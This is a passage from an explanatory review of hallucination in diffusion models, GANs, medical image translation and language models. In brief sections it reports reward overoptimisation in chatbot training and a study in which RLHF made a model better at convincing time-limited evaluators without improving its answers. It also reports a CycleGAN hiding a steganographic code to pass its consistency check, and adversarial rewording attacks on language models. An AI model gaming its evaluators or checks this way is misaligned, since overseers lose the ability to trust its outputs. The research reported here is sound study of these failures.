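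### Extra dimensions and local patches

Two other accounts explain impossible details without starting from the gap between clusters. Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, begin with a picture's local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent ways it can change slightly and still be a plausible output. A colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, but a hand can change in far fewer ways, such as turning, spreading its fingers or having lighter or darker skin. Sobieski and colleagues propose that hallucinations occur where the model has added spurious directions of change, such as one that varies the number of fingers.

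A diffusion model can estimate this dimension by removing noise. If software adds a little noise to a finished picture, the network can detect noise that makes the picture implausible, but not noise that turns one plausible hand into another. Each direction in which the picture can change and stay plausible adds about 1 to the network's total squared error, so the error estimates the number of these directions.

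Sobieski and colleagues had people label 128 generated hands as correct or hallucinated. The estimated dimension was higher for hallucinated hands, and it separated the two groups better than Aithal and colleagues' instability measure.

They then built a correction called intrinsic quenching. Near the end of generation, it adjusts samples with an unusually high estimated dimension to lower that dimension. To test it, they asked people to look for hallucinations in pictures without knowing which method had produced each one. The hallucination rate fell from 29.3% to 9.0% on hands and from 8.2% to 4.2% on faces.

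Quenching also moves samples towards peaks of the model's probability and away from the gaps between clusters, so these results do not show that spurious dimensions are the cause. The method reduced stray samples from 20.2% to 8.9% even on a two-dimensional grid of clusters, where the real data already vary in both dimensions and the model cannot add a spurious one. At least in that case, movement towards the peaks seems the better explanation.

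Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli proposed the other account in 2024. In their theory, a network that processes a picture through small windows matches each small region to patches from the training pictures. Adjacent regions can match patches from different pictures, so the result is a mosaic in which each piece fits those beside it. No step checks the hand as a whole, so it can end up with the wrong number of fingers. The theory applies most directly to convolutional networks, which work through such windows. Many newer generators also use attention, which connects distant parts of a picture, so the limitation should be weaker there. Bhosale and colleagues mention a bias towards local detail as a similar explanation for garbled lettering in pictures.

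The three accounts predict different errors in hands. Mode interpolation predicts faulty hands that lie between common types. Triaridis and colleagues point out that a hand with two thumbs fits this prediction, because it combines a left and a right hand seen from the back. A hand with five fingers and no thumb does not lie between any of the four types in their dataset.

If spurious dimensions cause the errors, faulty hands should be able to change in more ways than correct ones. For example, an extra finger could grow or shrink. This explanation fits extra fingers better than missing ones. If the patch theory is right, each finger should look right beside its neighbours even when there are too many or too few, and errors should become rarer if the network receives information about the whole hand at once.

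All three accounts allow a sharp, natural-looking hand with six fingers, so the existence of such pictures does not favour any of them. The accounts are also compatible. For example, a network limited to small neighbourhoods cannot represent a sudden change that depends on the total number of fingers, so its score will be too smooth where that change occurs.

### Counting fingers

In *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) separated wrong finger counts from other defects in generated hands. They trained a model on 5,050 photographs of hands with five visible fingers. One program rejected generated hands that were too blurred or deformed to count, and another counted the fingers on the rest. Checked against human judgements, the first program was more than 96% accurate and the second more than 99%.

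They then varied the sampler, the software that controls how each step uses the network's predictions. Fast samplers take a few large steps and add no fresh noise. A second-order sampler also estimates how the score will change during a step. The original diffusion sampler takes 1,000 small steps and adds a little noise at each one. The last column below is calculated from the published rates.

| Sampler | Steps | Wrong finger count | Too malformed to count | Wrong count among countable hands |
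|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, first-order | 25 | 13.0% | 18.1% | 15.8% |
| Fast, first-order | 50 | 13.9% | 12.5% | 15.8% |
| Fast, first-order | 100 | 14.6% | 10.6% | 16.3% |
| Fast, second-order | 25 | 14.5% | 9.3% | 16.0% |
| Fast, second-order | 50 | 16.0% | 7.2% | 17.2% |
| Fast, second-order | 100 | 15.4% | 8.9% | 16.9% |
| Original | 1,000 | 10.8% | 2.4% | 11.0% |

Increasing the number of sampling steps from 25 to 100 produced fewer malformed hands but more hands with the wrong number of fingers. With the first-order sampler, the same change reduced counting errors in simpler pictures, from 3.5% to 2.3% for geometric shapes and from 10.0% to 8.9% for computer-rendered mugs, apples and clocks.

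Fu and colleagues suggest that real hands have a more complicated distribution and that extra steps may amplify local inconsistencies, but they did not test this explanation. Part of the increase could instead come from how they classified the pictures. They would class a badly deformed six-fingered hand as malformed at 25 steps, but as a counting error if extra steps made it sharp. Among countable hands, the first-order sampler's error rate barely changed, so extra steps mostly failed to help rather than doing harm.

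Using more sampling steps might not remove impossible details, because extra steps make the sampler follow the learned score more exactly but do not correct the score itself. If the network's score is too weak to move a sample away from a six-fingered hand, smaller steps will follow the same faulty directions. Bhosale and colleagues found no consistent benefit for chess positions when they varied the number of steps from 50 to 250.

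The 1,000-step sampler performed best, but about one in nine of its countable hands still had the wrong number of fingers. It also differs from the fast samplers in adding fresh noise, which might move some samples out of the gaps between clusters.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common measure of picture quality, compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. Lower values are better. On the hand dataset, FID closely tracked the share of malformed hands, but wrong finger counts tended to become more common as FID improved. A developer who chose a sampler by FID could therefore get fewer malformed hands but more with the wrong number of fingers.

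Fu and colleagues reduced both types of error by training a model to generate each hand together with a mask, a silhouette of the hand. Across the fast samplers, wrong counts fell from 13–16% to 10–11%, though FID worsened. The improvement fits the patch theory, because the silhouette gives the network a simpler version of the whole hand, but learning the extra task might have helped for other reasons. The method also requires further training.

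### Corrections during generation

Other methods leave the trained network unchanged and correct its score as the picture forms. Triaridis and colleagues developed one called dynamic guidance. At each step, a separate classifier identifies the most probable class for the unfinished picture, and the software pushes the picture towards that class, so the target can change between steps. For example, if a picture should contain only one type of shape but is turning into a mixture, and the classifier rates triangles most probable, guidance strengthens the triangles.

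This method reduced hallucinations by 74% and 73% on two sets of shape pictures and by 45% on hands. Conventional classifier guidance reduced them by only about 18% on hands, with a margin of error just as large. The method needs a suitable set of classes and a classifier that works on noisy pictures, though software can create the classes by grouping similar training pictures.

It can also reduce variety. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the share of real pictures that fell within the estimated range of generated ones dropped from 61% to 52%, and some categories appeared too often. The share of generated pictures that fell within the estimated range of real ones rose from 53% to 77%.

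Chandran, Anumasa and Liu (2025), in *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models*, use a correction that requires no classes:

sharpened score = score − α × second derivative of the score

The second derivative measures how the curve bends, and α sets the strength of the correction. Between two clusters, the learned score dips to a low point, then climbs to a high point. The curve bends upwards at the low point and downwards at the high point, so subtracting the second derivative makes the dip deeper and the peak higher. This strengthens the push away from the gap on both sides, while hardly changing the score close to the cluster centres.

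In one dimension, sharpening reduced the number of stray samples from 250 to 28 out of 100,000. Among 1,000 shape pictures, hallucinated ones fell from 6.0% to 2.1%, but blank ones rose from 1.3% to 5.3%, and the share of good pictures stayed at 92%. Sharpening also takes more computation, because each corrected step for an image runs the network seven times instead of once. Dynamic guidance has had better results so far, but sharpening doesn't require anyone to choose classes.

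However, it is uncertain whether dynamic guidance reduces hallucinations in images of hands. Sobieski and colleagues tested it with a different hand model and sampler and found a hallucination rate of 29.7% with dynamic guidance and 29.3% without it. They were comparing dynamic guidance with their own method, so an independent test would be useful.

Most of this evidence comes from artificial data or from small models that draw only one type of subject. The exact score is known only for the artificial clusters, so Aithal and colleagues' substitution cannot be done with photographs. The largest systems tested were versions of Stable Diffusion, which is openly released, and the gains on them were smaller than those on toy data. None of the experiments covers the closed commercial generators that many people use.

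Triaridis and colleagues adapted dynamic guidance to text prompts for Stable Diffusion 2.1. A language model wrote more specific versions of each prompt. For "a horse in a field", these included a galloping horse and a horse lying down. During generation, another model selected the version closest to the partly formed image. Eighteen people judged 45.3% of the resulting images to contain hallucinations, compared with 52.7% of those made without the method.

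Sobieski and colleagues tried quenching on Stable Diffusion XL with a prompt they chose because it often produced bad hands. The rate of bad hands fell from 77.1% to 53.1% on 64 pictures, but no single setting worked for every type of error. They suggest that a high estimated dimension may indicate an extra finger in one picture and an intricate but correct background in another.

Fu and colleagues generated 5,050 hands with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and found that changing the sampler affected the errors much as it had in the small hand model. This supports applying the counting results to larger systems, but it does not show which of the three accounts is correct.

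### Interpolation that people want

The same smoothing that produces impossible hands also helps a model produce new pictures. Kamb and Ganguli emphasise that a network that learned the exact score for a finite training set would only reproduce the training pictures. A model that has seen hands with light and dark skin should be able to draw one with a skin tone in between. Removing every sample that falls between training examples would also remove this ability.

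Triaridis and colleagues distinguish between directions of interpolation. Interpolating between skin tones is desirable, but interpolating between finger positions can produce an impossible hand. In their shapes experiment, dynamic guidance sharpened the score along a direction that changed the type of shape, but barely changed it along a direction that moved a shape across the picture. Dynamic guidance is a good solution when someone can choose classes that separate acceptable changes from unacceptable ones, information that general sharpening lacks.

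The definition based on the true distribution helps to keep the two apart, because a new sample is a hallucination only if the distribution makes it negligibly probable. Bhosale and colleagues could check this for chess, which has around 10⁴⁴ valid positions, far more than any training set could contain. Out of 190,000 generated boards, their penalty increased the number that were both valid and new from 60,842 to 77,421. A model can therefore make fewer errors and produce more novelty at the same time. (The program checked rules such as one king per side, not whether a real game could reach the position.)

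Sobieski and colleagues found that hallucinated hands had an unusually high intrinsic dimension, and they cite earlier work in which pictures memorised from the training set had an unusually low one. Lowering the dimension too far might therefore replace an invented hand with a copied one, which is one reason to correct only samples with unusually high values.

The choice is harder when nobody knows the true distribution. Chandran and colleagues think sharpening is poorly suited to designing new proteins, because a region where the model is uncertain may contain a design that works. Laboratory tests are a better filter for protein designs than a rule that discards every unfamiliar sample.

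## Adversarial training and the outputs it was not meant to produce

A diffusion model learns from a known target, because the noise it is trained to predict was added by software, which can compare the prediction with the actual noise. The generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) has no such target and learns instead from a second network, the discriminator, which estimates how likely each picture is to be real. In adversarial training, the generator is trained to raise that estimate for its own pictures, while the discriminator is trained to tell them from real ones.

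Many researchers also use "adversarial training" to mean training a model on inputs that someone has altered to make it fail, so that it learns to withstand them. Robust training is a clearer name for this defence against errors. Adversarial training in the other sense, a contest between two networks, can cause unwanted errors, such as a tumour in the brain scan of a healthy patient.

### What the generator is rewarded for

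Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the design and compared it to a contest between counterfeiters and the police. The generator G turns a list of random numbers, z, into a picture, G(z). The discriminator D receives a picture x and returns D(x), the probability that x came from the training data. One formula scores both networks:

V = average of log D(x) over real pictures + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated pictures

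Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. If the discriminator gives real pictures 0.9 and generated ones 0.2, V is −0.33. If it cannot tell them apart and gives everything 0.5, V is −1.39. Early in training, the discriminator rejects generated pictures so easily that the formula gives the generator little guidance. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same end point.

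For a fixed generator, they proved that the best possible discriminator is:

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

Here p_data(x) is the probability density of x among real pictures, and p_g(x) is its density among generated ones. If a kind of picture is three times as common among real pictures as among generated ones, the best discriminator gives it a score of 0.75. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes this score as a measure of the local balance between the two densities.

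Putting D* back into the first formula gives the generator's score against the best discriminator:

V = −log 4 + 2 × JSD(p_data, p_g)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only if they are identical. The generator therefore does best when its pictures have the same distribution as the training data. At that point D* is 0.5 everywhere and V is −log 4, or −1.39.

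Adversarial training may not converge in real systems. The proof that it converges assumes that the generator's distribution can change freely, but developers can only adjust a network's parameters. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) states that the convergence results do not apply to that case. *Data Synthesis and Adversarial Networks* (Osuala, Kushibar and colleagues, 2022), a review of 164 publications on cancer imaging, still described convergence as an open research problem. In one well-known failure, the generator turns many different random inputs into nearly the same picture.

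Even a GAN that converged perfectly could produce wrong outputs, because the formula compares whole collections of pictures and doesn't specify which output belongs to which input. This is harmless when the input is random noise, but it can cause errors when a GAN translates one kind of picture into another. Suppose 50 of 100 patients have tumours, and half of the scans in the target collection show them. A translator could erase every real tumour, add one to every healthy patient's scan, and still produce tumours in half of its outputs. If the scans looked realistic, the translator would get the best possible score despite being wrong about every patient.

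### Tumours that appear and vanish

Doctors can use different MRI settings to bring out different features of the same slice of brain. Two common types of scan are FLAIR and T1. Software that turned one into the other could save scanning time, but it would be useful only if the converted scan still showed whatever was wrong with the patient.

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, tested this with 1,700 slices from a set of synthetic brain scans. Half showed a tumour, and each slice was available in both versions. They used 1,400 slices to build training sets and held back 300, of which 53% showed tumours. They varied the share of tumour images in the T1 training data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. At each share, they trained one model with each of three losses (the penalties that training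 is meant to reduce), for a total of 33 models.

A CycleGAN trains one translator from Flair to T1 and another from T1 back to Flair, with a discriminator for each type. It does not need both versions of any patient's scan. To tie each output to its input, it adds a cycle-consistency loss, which penalises any difference between the original scan and the result of translating it there and back. A conditional GAN gives its discriminator the Flair scan along with the T1 scan, so that it can reject a realistic T1 scan that doesn't match the Flair scan. The L1 loss measures how much each output pixel differs from the same pixel in the patient's real T1 scan, without using a discriminator.

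Cohen and colleagues used a small image classifier in place of a doctor to label the translated scans as healthy or not. They also measured the average pixel error against the real T1 scans.

| Loss | Scans needed for training | Result as the tumour share rose |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | Unpaired | The classifier found tumours in more and more of the translated scans |
| Conditional GAN | Paired | Labels were steadier, but the pixel error changed with the tumour share |
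| L1 | Paired | Least change, with a large error on tumours only when training contained none |

The formula for the best discriminator explains why CycleGAN changed the diagnosis. Suppose that 10% of the T1 training scans show tumours, but a translator that preserves every tumour produces outputs of which 50% show them. If we consider only whether a scan shows a tumour, the best discriminator gives tumour scans a score D of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, and healthy scans 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64. The generator's penalty, −log D, is then 1.79 for a tumour scan and 0.44 for a healthy one. Erasing tumours lowers the penalty until only 10% of the outputs contain one. If 90% of the training scans showed tumours, adding them would lower the penalty instead.

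The L1 loss creates no such pressure. At the 0% setting, the model trained with it failed on tumours because its training data contained none, so it could not learn how a tumour should look in a T1 scan. The model trained only on tumour scans could still translate healthy ones, probably because those scans also contain plenty of healthy tissue.

The classifier was right only 80% of the time, so individual percentages are unreliable. But a constant error rate would obscure a steady trend rather than create one, and the changes were also visible by eye. In some examples, the tumour shrank or grew as the training share changed, even though the classifier labelled the output of all 33 models correctly.

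The comparison between losses is less secure. Half of the Flair scans used to train CycleGAN were healthy, whatever the share of healthy T1 scans, while the other two methods had the same healthy share in both sets. This mismatch could account for some of CycleGAN's poor result. But it is realistic, since people choose CycleGAN when they lack matching scans.

Cohen and colleagues skewed the training data on purpose and called their opening demonstration a caricature. A hospital whose T1 archive came mostly from cancer patients could produce the same skew by accident. The researchers recommended that doctors not interpret translated scans directly, but did not object to using such scans as extra training data for other software.

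### A photograph hidden in a map

The cycle-consistency loss should penalise the removal of a tumour, because the second translator cannot restore a tumour that is missing from the T1 scan, and the round trip should then fail. But Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) had already found, in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, that a CycleGAN can pass this check without preserving what a person can see.

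Chu and colleagues trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One photograph showed a pattern of black dots on a white roof. The generated map showed the roof as solid grey, but the photograph reconstructed from that map had the dots in the right places. When they amplified the map's local contrast, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern in areas that had looked blank.

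Adding random noise to the map confirmed that this pattern carried the information. Noise with a standard deviation of only 3 out of 256 brightness levels changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as stronger noise did. Ordinary JPEG compression of the map destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied little from one pixel to the next had hardly any effect, so most of the detail was not stored in the broad shapes that people read as a map.

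In another test, the researchers pasted a tree onto a grass field in the photograph, first in one place and then in another, and recorded how the map changed each time. When they added both changes to the original map, the reconstructed photograph contained both trees. The faint pattern was therefore a code in which separate features could be added together.

Training produced this code because the map's visible content is not enough to recover the right photograph, since many photographs, with different roofs and trees, correspond to the same map. The discriminator penalized unrealistic maps and the cycle loss penalized inaccurate reconstructions of the photograph, and hiding a faint code in a realistic map kept both penalties low.

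Nothing visible in the map was false and the reconstructed photograph was accurate, so neither picture was itself a hallucination. The danger is treating a successful round trip as evidence of a faithful translation. Cohen and colleagues cite this result to explain why the cycle loss gives no guarantee. A translated scan could look healthy to a doctor and still carry enough faint detail for the second translator to restore the tumour. They did not look for such hidden detail in their scans, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

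The code also makes the second translator easy to manipulate. Chu and colleagues chose a target photograph, then searched for small changes to an unrelated map that would make the translator produce that photograph. They succeeded with virtually any map, and the altered map looked the same as the original. The changes needed became smaller as training went on. They compare CycleGAN training to a continuous attack on the second translator, in which training also adjusts that translator to help the attack succeed. Both the code and this weakness are unintended results of the losses that the developers chose.

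### What later medical work found

Researchers have reported similar errors in other kinds of medical images. *Virtual Histology with Photon Absorption Remote Sensing* (2023) used software to give unstained tissue the colours that pathologists expect. A CycleGAN trained on unmatched images added or removed structures, but the same design trained on loosely matched images avoided these errors in all four types of tissue shown. In *Generative models*, a preliminary test in spine imaging, translating X-rays to MRI affected the number of visible vertebrae and the occurrence of fractures.

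Some errors in translated brain scans are easy to miss because tumours are small. *Unsupervised Tumor-Aware Distillation for Multi-Modal Brain Image Translation* (2024) compared translated scans with real ones, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical pictures. StarGAN, an established translation method, scored 0.85 on the whole picture and 0.59 in a rectangle around the tumour. Tumours vary more than healthy tissue, so the lower score does not mean that a tumour has vanished. But a developer who checked only the whole-picture score would overlook the area that matters most to a doctor.

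Sallé, Andrade-Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-modal tumor segmentation using generative blending augmentation and self-training*, trained CycleGAN several times with identical settings and found that the same tumour looked different after each run. They add that researchers commonly train several times and keep the model whose results look best. The variation between runs is a reason for caution about any single one of Cohen and colleagues' 33 models, but less so about a trend across 11 of them. The work of Sallé and colleagues also leaves the problem of balance unsolved, because nobody can choose the right share of tumours for training without knowing how common they will be among future patients.

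Kim, Jin and colleagues (2024) found in *Tackling Structural Hallucination in Image Translation with Local Diffusion* that diffusion models, like GANs, struggled with tumours unlike those in their training data. Generating the unfamiliar region separately from the rest of the picture reduced misdiagnosis by 40% on medical data and 25% on natural images.

Some evidence also supports translation. *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction* describes a GAN trained on 152 patients with large tumours of the pituitary gland. Neuroradiologists largely could not distinguish its scans from real ones, but this is weak evidence of fidelity because the discriminator trains the generator to make scans that look real. The synthetic scans also predicted the consistency of the tumours about as well as real scans did, which is better evidence. In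 69 patients from three other hospitals, predictions based on them ranked a random pair of tumours by consistency correctly about 79% of the time.

The hardest cases are translated scans that show more than the originals. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Lesion-Specific Image Synthesis in Multiple Sclerosis Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, synthetic scans showed about 20% more multiple sclerosis lesions than the scans used to make them. The extra lesions would help doctors if they are real and mislead them otherwise. The software therefore also produces an uncertainty map to help radiologists decide whether to trust a finding.

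### Paglen's trained hallucinations

Medical researchers try to avoid invented features, but the artist Trevor Paglen set out to produce them. For his series *Adversarially Evolved Hallucinations*, begun in 2017, he trained pairs of networks on unusual image collections and used them to make pictures.

In the conversation *Influencing machines* (Paglen and Downey, 2025), Paglen explains that he gathered pictures under themes from literature, folklore, philosophy and art. He calls the thirteen collections corpuses. "Omens and Portents" contains pictures of rainbows, comets, eclipses and black cats, and "American Predators" contains pictures of Venus flytraps, wolves, drones and Mark Zuckerberg. Paglen wanted to challenge the assumptions that the world divides neatly into categories and that a labelled picture corresponds simply to a thing.

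He first trained a discriminator to distinguish the categories in a collection. A generator then produced random noise, and the discriminator returned a confidence score for the category he wanted, such as a comet. The generator repeatedly adjusted its picture until the score was high. The finished works look only roughly like their subjects. *Rainbow*, for example, has a murky sky crossed by fiery streaks.

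Paglen could also direct the generator towards a single unit inside the discriminator. A network recognises a banana by combining responses to simpler features, such as arcs, yellow gradients and brown spots. Instead of a cat, Paglen could request a picture of "neuron 7382", meaning whatever most strongly activated that unit. He notes that this was practical with the small models of the 2010s but would be far harder with recent ones.

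This differs from the contest that Goodfellow and colleagues described, in which the discriminator separates real pictures from generated ones and keeps learning as the generator improves. In Paglen's account, the discriminator separates comets from black cats, and he mentions only the generator changing in response to the scores. He says he is simplifying, and Paglen Studio's *Hallucinations* describes the two networks as going "back and forth", so the software may have done more. As he describes it, the method is closer to DeepDream, which changes a picture to raise a fixed network's score.

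What we can learn from the pictures depends on whether the generator was trained against a standard discriminator or a classifier. A standard discriminator learns to reject a picture that looks nothing like a real comet. A classifier that has learned only comets and cats must label every picture as one or the other. Paglen's example is a dinner plate, which it would call a comet because of its curves. A generator trained against such a classifier can score highly by producing a strange picture that is merely very unlike a cat.

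### Is hallucination central to these models?

In *The Return of the Uncanny*, the visual-culture scholar Anthony Downey uses Paglen's pictures to argue that "the event of hallucination is central to the functioning of neural networks". *Uncanny Returns*, his shorter version of the essay, likewise calls hallucination fundamental to AI rather than a glitch or side effect.

Downey argues that because a network learns statistical patterns from pictures that people have selected and labelled, its outputs are estimates based on those patterns rather than records of the world. He takes the confident mistakes of neural networks as a sign that they are prone to inventing objects. In a GAN, training also rewards the generator for deceiving the discriminator, and pictures that pass count as real however bizarre they look. He concludes that hallucination is part of how these systems normally work.

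The description of training is correct, but it is not enough to establish Downey's conclusion. A weather forecast is also an estimate based on past patterns, and it can still be right. Paglen goes further and places every AI output on a "scale of hallucination". If even a correct label is on that scale, we need another word to distinguish correct labels from wrong ones. A hallucination in the usual sense requires a mismatch with some reference, and an output does not mismatch its reference just because it is a statistical estimate.

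Downey's evidence for confident mistakes comes mostly from image classifiers. In one example, a classifier consistently labelled a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. Researchers had designed the turtle to cause that error, after picking "rifle" at random as the target. In another, a network identified pictures resembling static as an armadillo and a cheetah with 99.6% confidence. Those pictures also came from work on producing images that fool classifiers. These results prove that someone can find inputs on which a classifier fails badly, but they don't show how often it fails on ordinary pictures.

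A classifier chooses a label from a fixed list, so if it calls a turtle a rifle, it has mislabeled a real object. A generator produces the picture itself. Weakness in one kind of network is not evidence of weakness in the other, even if both have many layers of artificial neurons.

A generator trained to raise a classifier's score may learn to produce any picture that the classifier wrongly scores highly. Paglen describes his method this way, so the fooled classifiers help to explain his pictures. They are weaker evidence about GANs in general, because a standard discriminator trains on the generator's latest pictures and can learn to reject them. Chu and colleagues' maps are more relevant to GANs, because in that case one generator learned to exploit another network's sensitivity to tiny changes.

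Downey also wrongly has the discriminator assign a category to each picture. The original design does not do this, though Osuala and colleagues describe a later variant that judges both category and realism. In theory, the best discriminator gives a score of 0 to a bizarre picture that never occurs among the real ones. In practice, some bizarre pictures pass because the discriminator is imperfect. Downey himself says the goal is to make generated samples indistinguishable from real ones. A generator of faces that achieved this would produce no impossible faces.

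Yet he is right that a hallucination is not always a malfunction. The tumours in Cohen and colleagues' scans support this much better than the turtle does, because the training objective favoured the false result in the scans. How far the claim holds depends on the task. Matching the distribution is enough when a model invents a new face, but a scan must also be accurate about the particular patient.

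Downey worries more broadly that people treat a network's guesses as facts, for instance when a face-recognition system assigns someone a threat level. He cites a 2020 AlgorithmWatch investigation in which Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned person's hand as a gun, but used the label "electronic device" for a similar picture of a light-skinned person. This example involved no specially constructed object, and the concern does not depend on the claim that hallucination is central to generators.

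### Rewards for language models

Chatbot developers also train one network against another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate network called the reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Like Paglen's classifier, the reward model usually stays fixed while the other network learns, so training pushes the chatbot toward any answers that the reward model overrates.

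Suppose a reward model overrates one answer in 1,000 so badly that it scores higher than any good answer. A random answer has a 0.1% chance of being overrated, but if software generates 1,000 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance rises to 63%. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI tested this kind of optimisation, using a separate "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. As they optimised answers against an imperfect copy of that model, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the copy's score kept rising.

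People can be misled in a similar way. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that after training on human feedback, a language model became better at convincing time-limited evaluators that its answers were right, but no better at the tasks. Such training could encourage hallucinations that look well supported.

Training a chatbot with a reward model only partly resembles training a GAN. The reward model scores each answer individually, alongside its question, so it can penalise an answer that ignores the question. Developers also limit how far the chatbot may move from its earlier version, and they can collect new human judgements and retrain the reward model. The method does not require the answers to match the distribution of a target collection.

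Training can increase hallucination even without a learned judge. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A fixed rule gave 1 point for the correct answer and 0 for anything else. Every question included the option to reply "I don't know" if necessary, but all the problems had answers, so that reply never earned a point.

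After this training, the models declined to answer fewer unanswerable questions. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%. Shi and colleagues call this drop the "hallucination tax". Here, the grading that rewards guessing is part of the training itself.

They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. The arrows in the table compare training without and with these problems.

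| Model | Declined, unanswerable word problems | Declined, unanswerable factual questions | Correct, school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems in training, and began to decline reliably at 30%. OpenAI's o3-mini had made the unanswerable problems by altering ordinary ones, for example by deleting a key number. Two of the researchers checked a sample and found that only 87% had been altered correctly. Training on the rest could reward a model for declining questions it might have answered.

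Shi and colleagues interpret the results on factual questions as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. Their tests do not establish this, because all five sets of answerable questions were mathematical. A model that declined every factual question, even one about the capital of France, would have scored 100% in the third column. The drop in refusals before the remedy is better supported, because it appeared in all four models and on all three unanswerable sets.

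The result resembles Cohen and colleagues' brain scans more than it resembles a fooled judge. Their translation model removed tumours because its target set had none, and the language models stopped saying "I don't know" because their training set had no unanswerable problems. In both cases, training rewarded outputs that suited the examples, and the examples lacked something that occurs in real use.

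The experiment with unanswerable problems shows that reinforcement learning does not have to reduce abstention. GPT-5-mini, a later reasoning model, still declined to answer most SimpleQA questions. Shi and colleagues studied models with at most 8 billion parameters, so their figures are not reliable estimates for current commercial systems.

### Training against hostile inputs

Robust training addresses errors that someone induces by altering the input. At each step, software searches for a small change that makes the current model fail, then trains the model to give the correct answer anyway:

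minimise the average, over training examples, of the largest loss that any permitted change can cause

In adversarial training on images, a permitted change might shift each pixel's brightness by no more than a few levels. Training on such changes makes a classifier much harder to fool with changes of that kind, but gives less protection against others, such as a new texture on a turtle or a sticker on a road sign.

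Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary pictures, because the model learns to ignore faint details that were sometimes useful. It also takes more computation, roughly eight times as much if the search for each harmful change takes seven steps.

Robust training would not have preserved the tumours in Cohen and colleagues' scans, since nobody had altered the inputs. It might help with the photographs hidden in the maps. Noise of only 3 brightness levels ruined Chu and colleagues' reconstructions, so adding such noise to the maps throughout training should make a faint code useless. The translators would then have to use a stronger code, which the discriminator might detect, or reconstruct the photograph less accurately.

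## Errors brought on by altering the input

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err. To describe one, we have to state what the attacker may change, what has to stay the same, and which error the attacker wants. In one example, researchers changed the texture of a 3D-printed turtle but kept its shape, aiming to make a model label it "rifle". An attacker can also accept any error instead of seeking a specific one.

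What stays the same decides whether the output is an error. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SECA*, use the question of what p is if 24 = 2p. If someone changes the equation to 24 = 3p and the model answers 8, the model is right. If someone adds an instruction to answer falsely, a false answer shows only that the model obeys. Liang and colleagues therefore allow only rewordings that keep the meaning and read naturally, such as asking for p if doubling it gives 24. Their search has this form:

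maximise the probability of a chosen wrong answer, over all natural rewordings with the same meaning

This resembles the search inside robust training, but here nobody uses the result to correct the model.

### Translations unrelated to the source

In 2018 Katherine Lee and colleagues at Google inserted a single token into sentences that neural translation systems had handled acceptably. Some of the new translations were unrelated to the source sentence. The researchers were not aiming for any particular wrong translation. Liu and colleagues trace the original notion of hallucination in translation to this work, which focused on errors caused by such small changes, called perturbations.

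In 2021 Vikas Raunak, Arul Menezes and Marcin Junczys-Dowmunt investigated why altering some sentences makes translation models hallucinate. They estimated how strongly a model had memorised a training example by comparing models trained with and without it. If only the models that saw the example translate it well, they have probably memorised it instead of learning a rule that covers it. The most memorised examples were also the most likely to produce hallucinations when the researchers perturbed them by inserting a token. A plausible explanation is that the extra token spoils the match with the memorised sentence, and the model has no general rule to use instead.

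Translation systems also hallucinate on sentences that nobody has altered. Raunak and colleagues linked these hallucinations to noise in the training data, meaning source sentences paired with the wrong translations. When they added mismatched pairs to the data, the systems produced fluent translations unrelated to the source and translations that repeated a phrase over and over. For example, if a web-scraped collection pairs many German sentences with the same English cookie notice, a model could learn to produce that notice for difficult German sentences.

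An unrelated translation can come from a perturbed input or from bad data, and the output may look the same in either case. These systems were much smaller than current language models and could only translate, so we can infer little about today's chatbots from their error rates.

### A medical test that does not exist

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested whether language models would accept invented medical details. They wrote 300 descriptions of imaginary patients, which physicians checked. Each contained one fabricated laboratory test, physical sign or disease, and had a short and a long version with the same medical content. They tested six models on these descriptions with ordinary settings, with a prompt designed to reduce hallucinations, and at a temperature of zero. They counted an answer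 as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the fabricated detail, for instance by explaining what the invented test measures.

Omar and colleagues report that models hallucinated, elaborating on fabricated details in the input, at rates of 50% to 82% across models and prompting methods. That range evidently excludes results with the protective prompt, which lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o did best, and its rate fell from 53% to 23% with that prompt. Short descriptions led to slightly more hallucinations than long ones.

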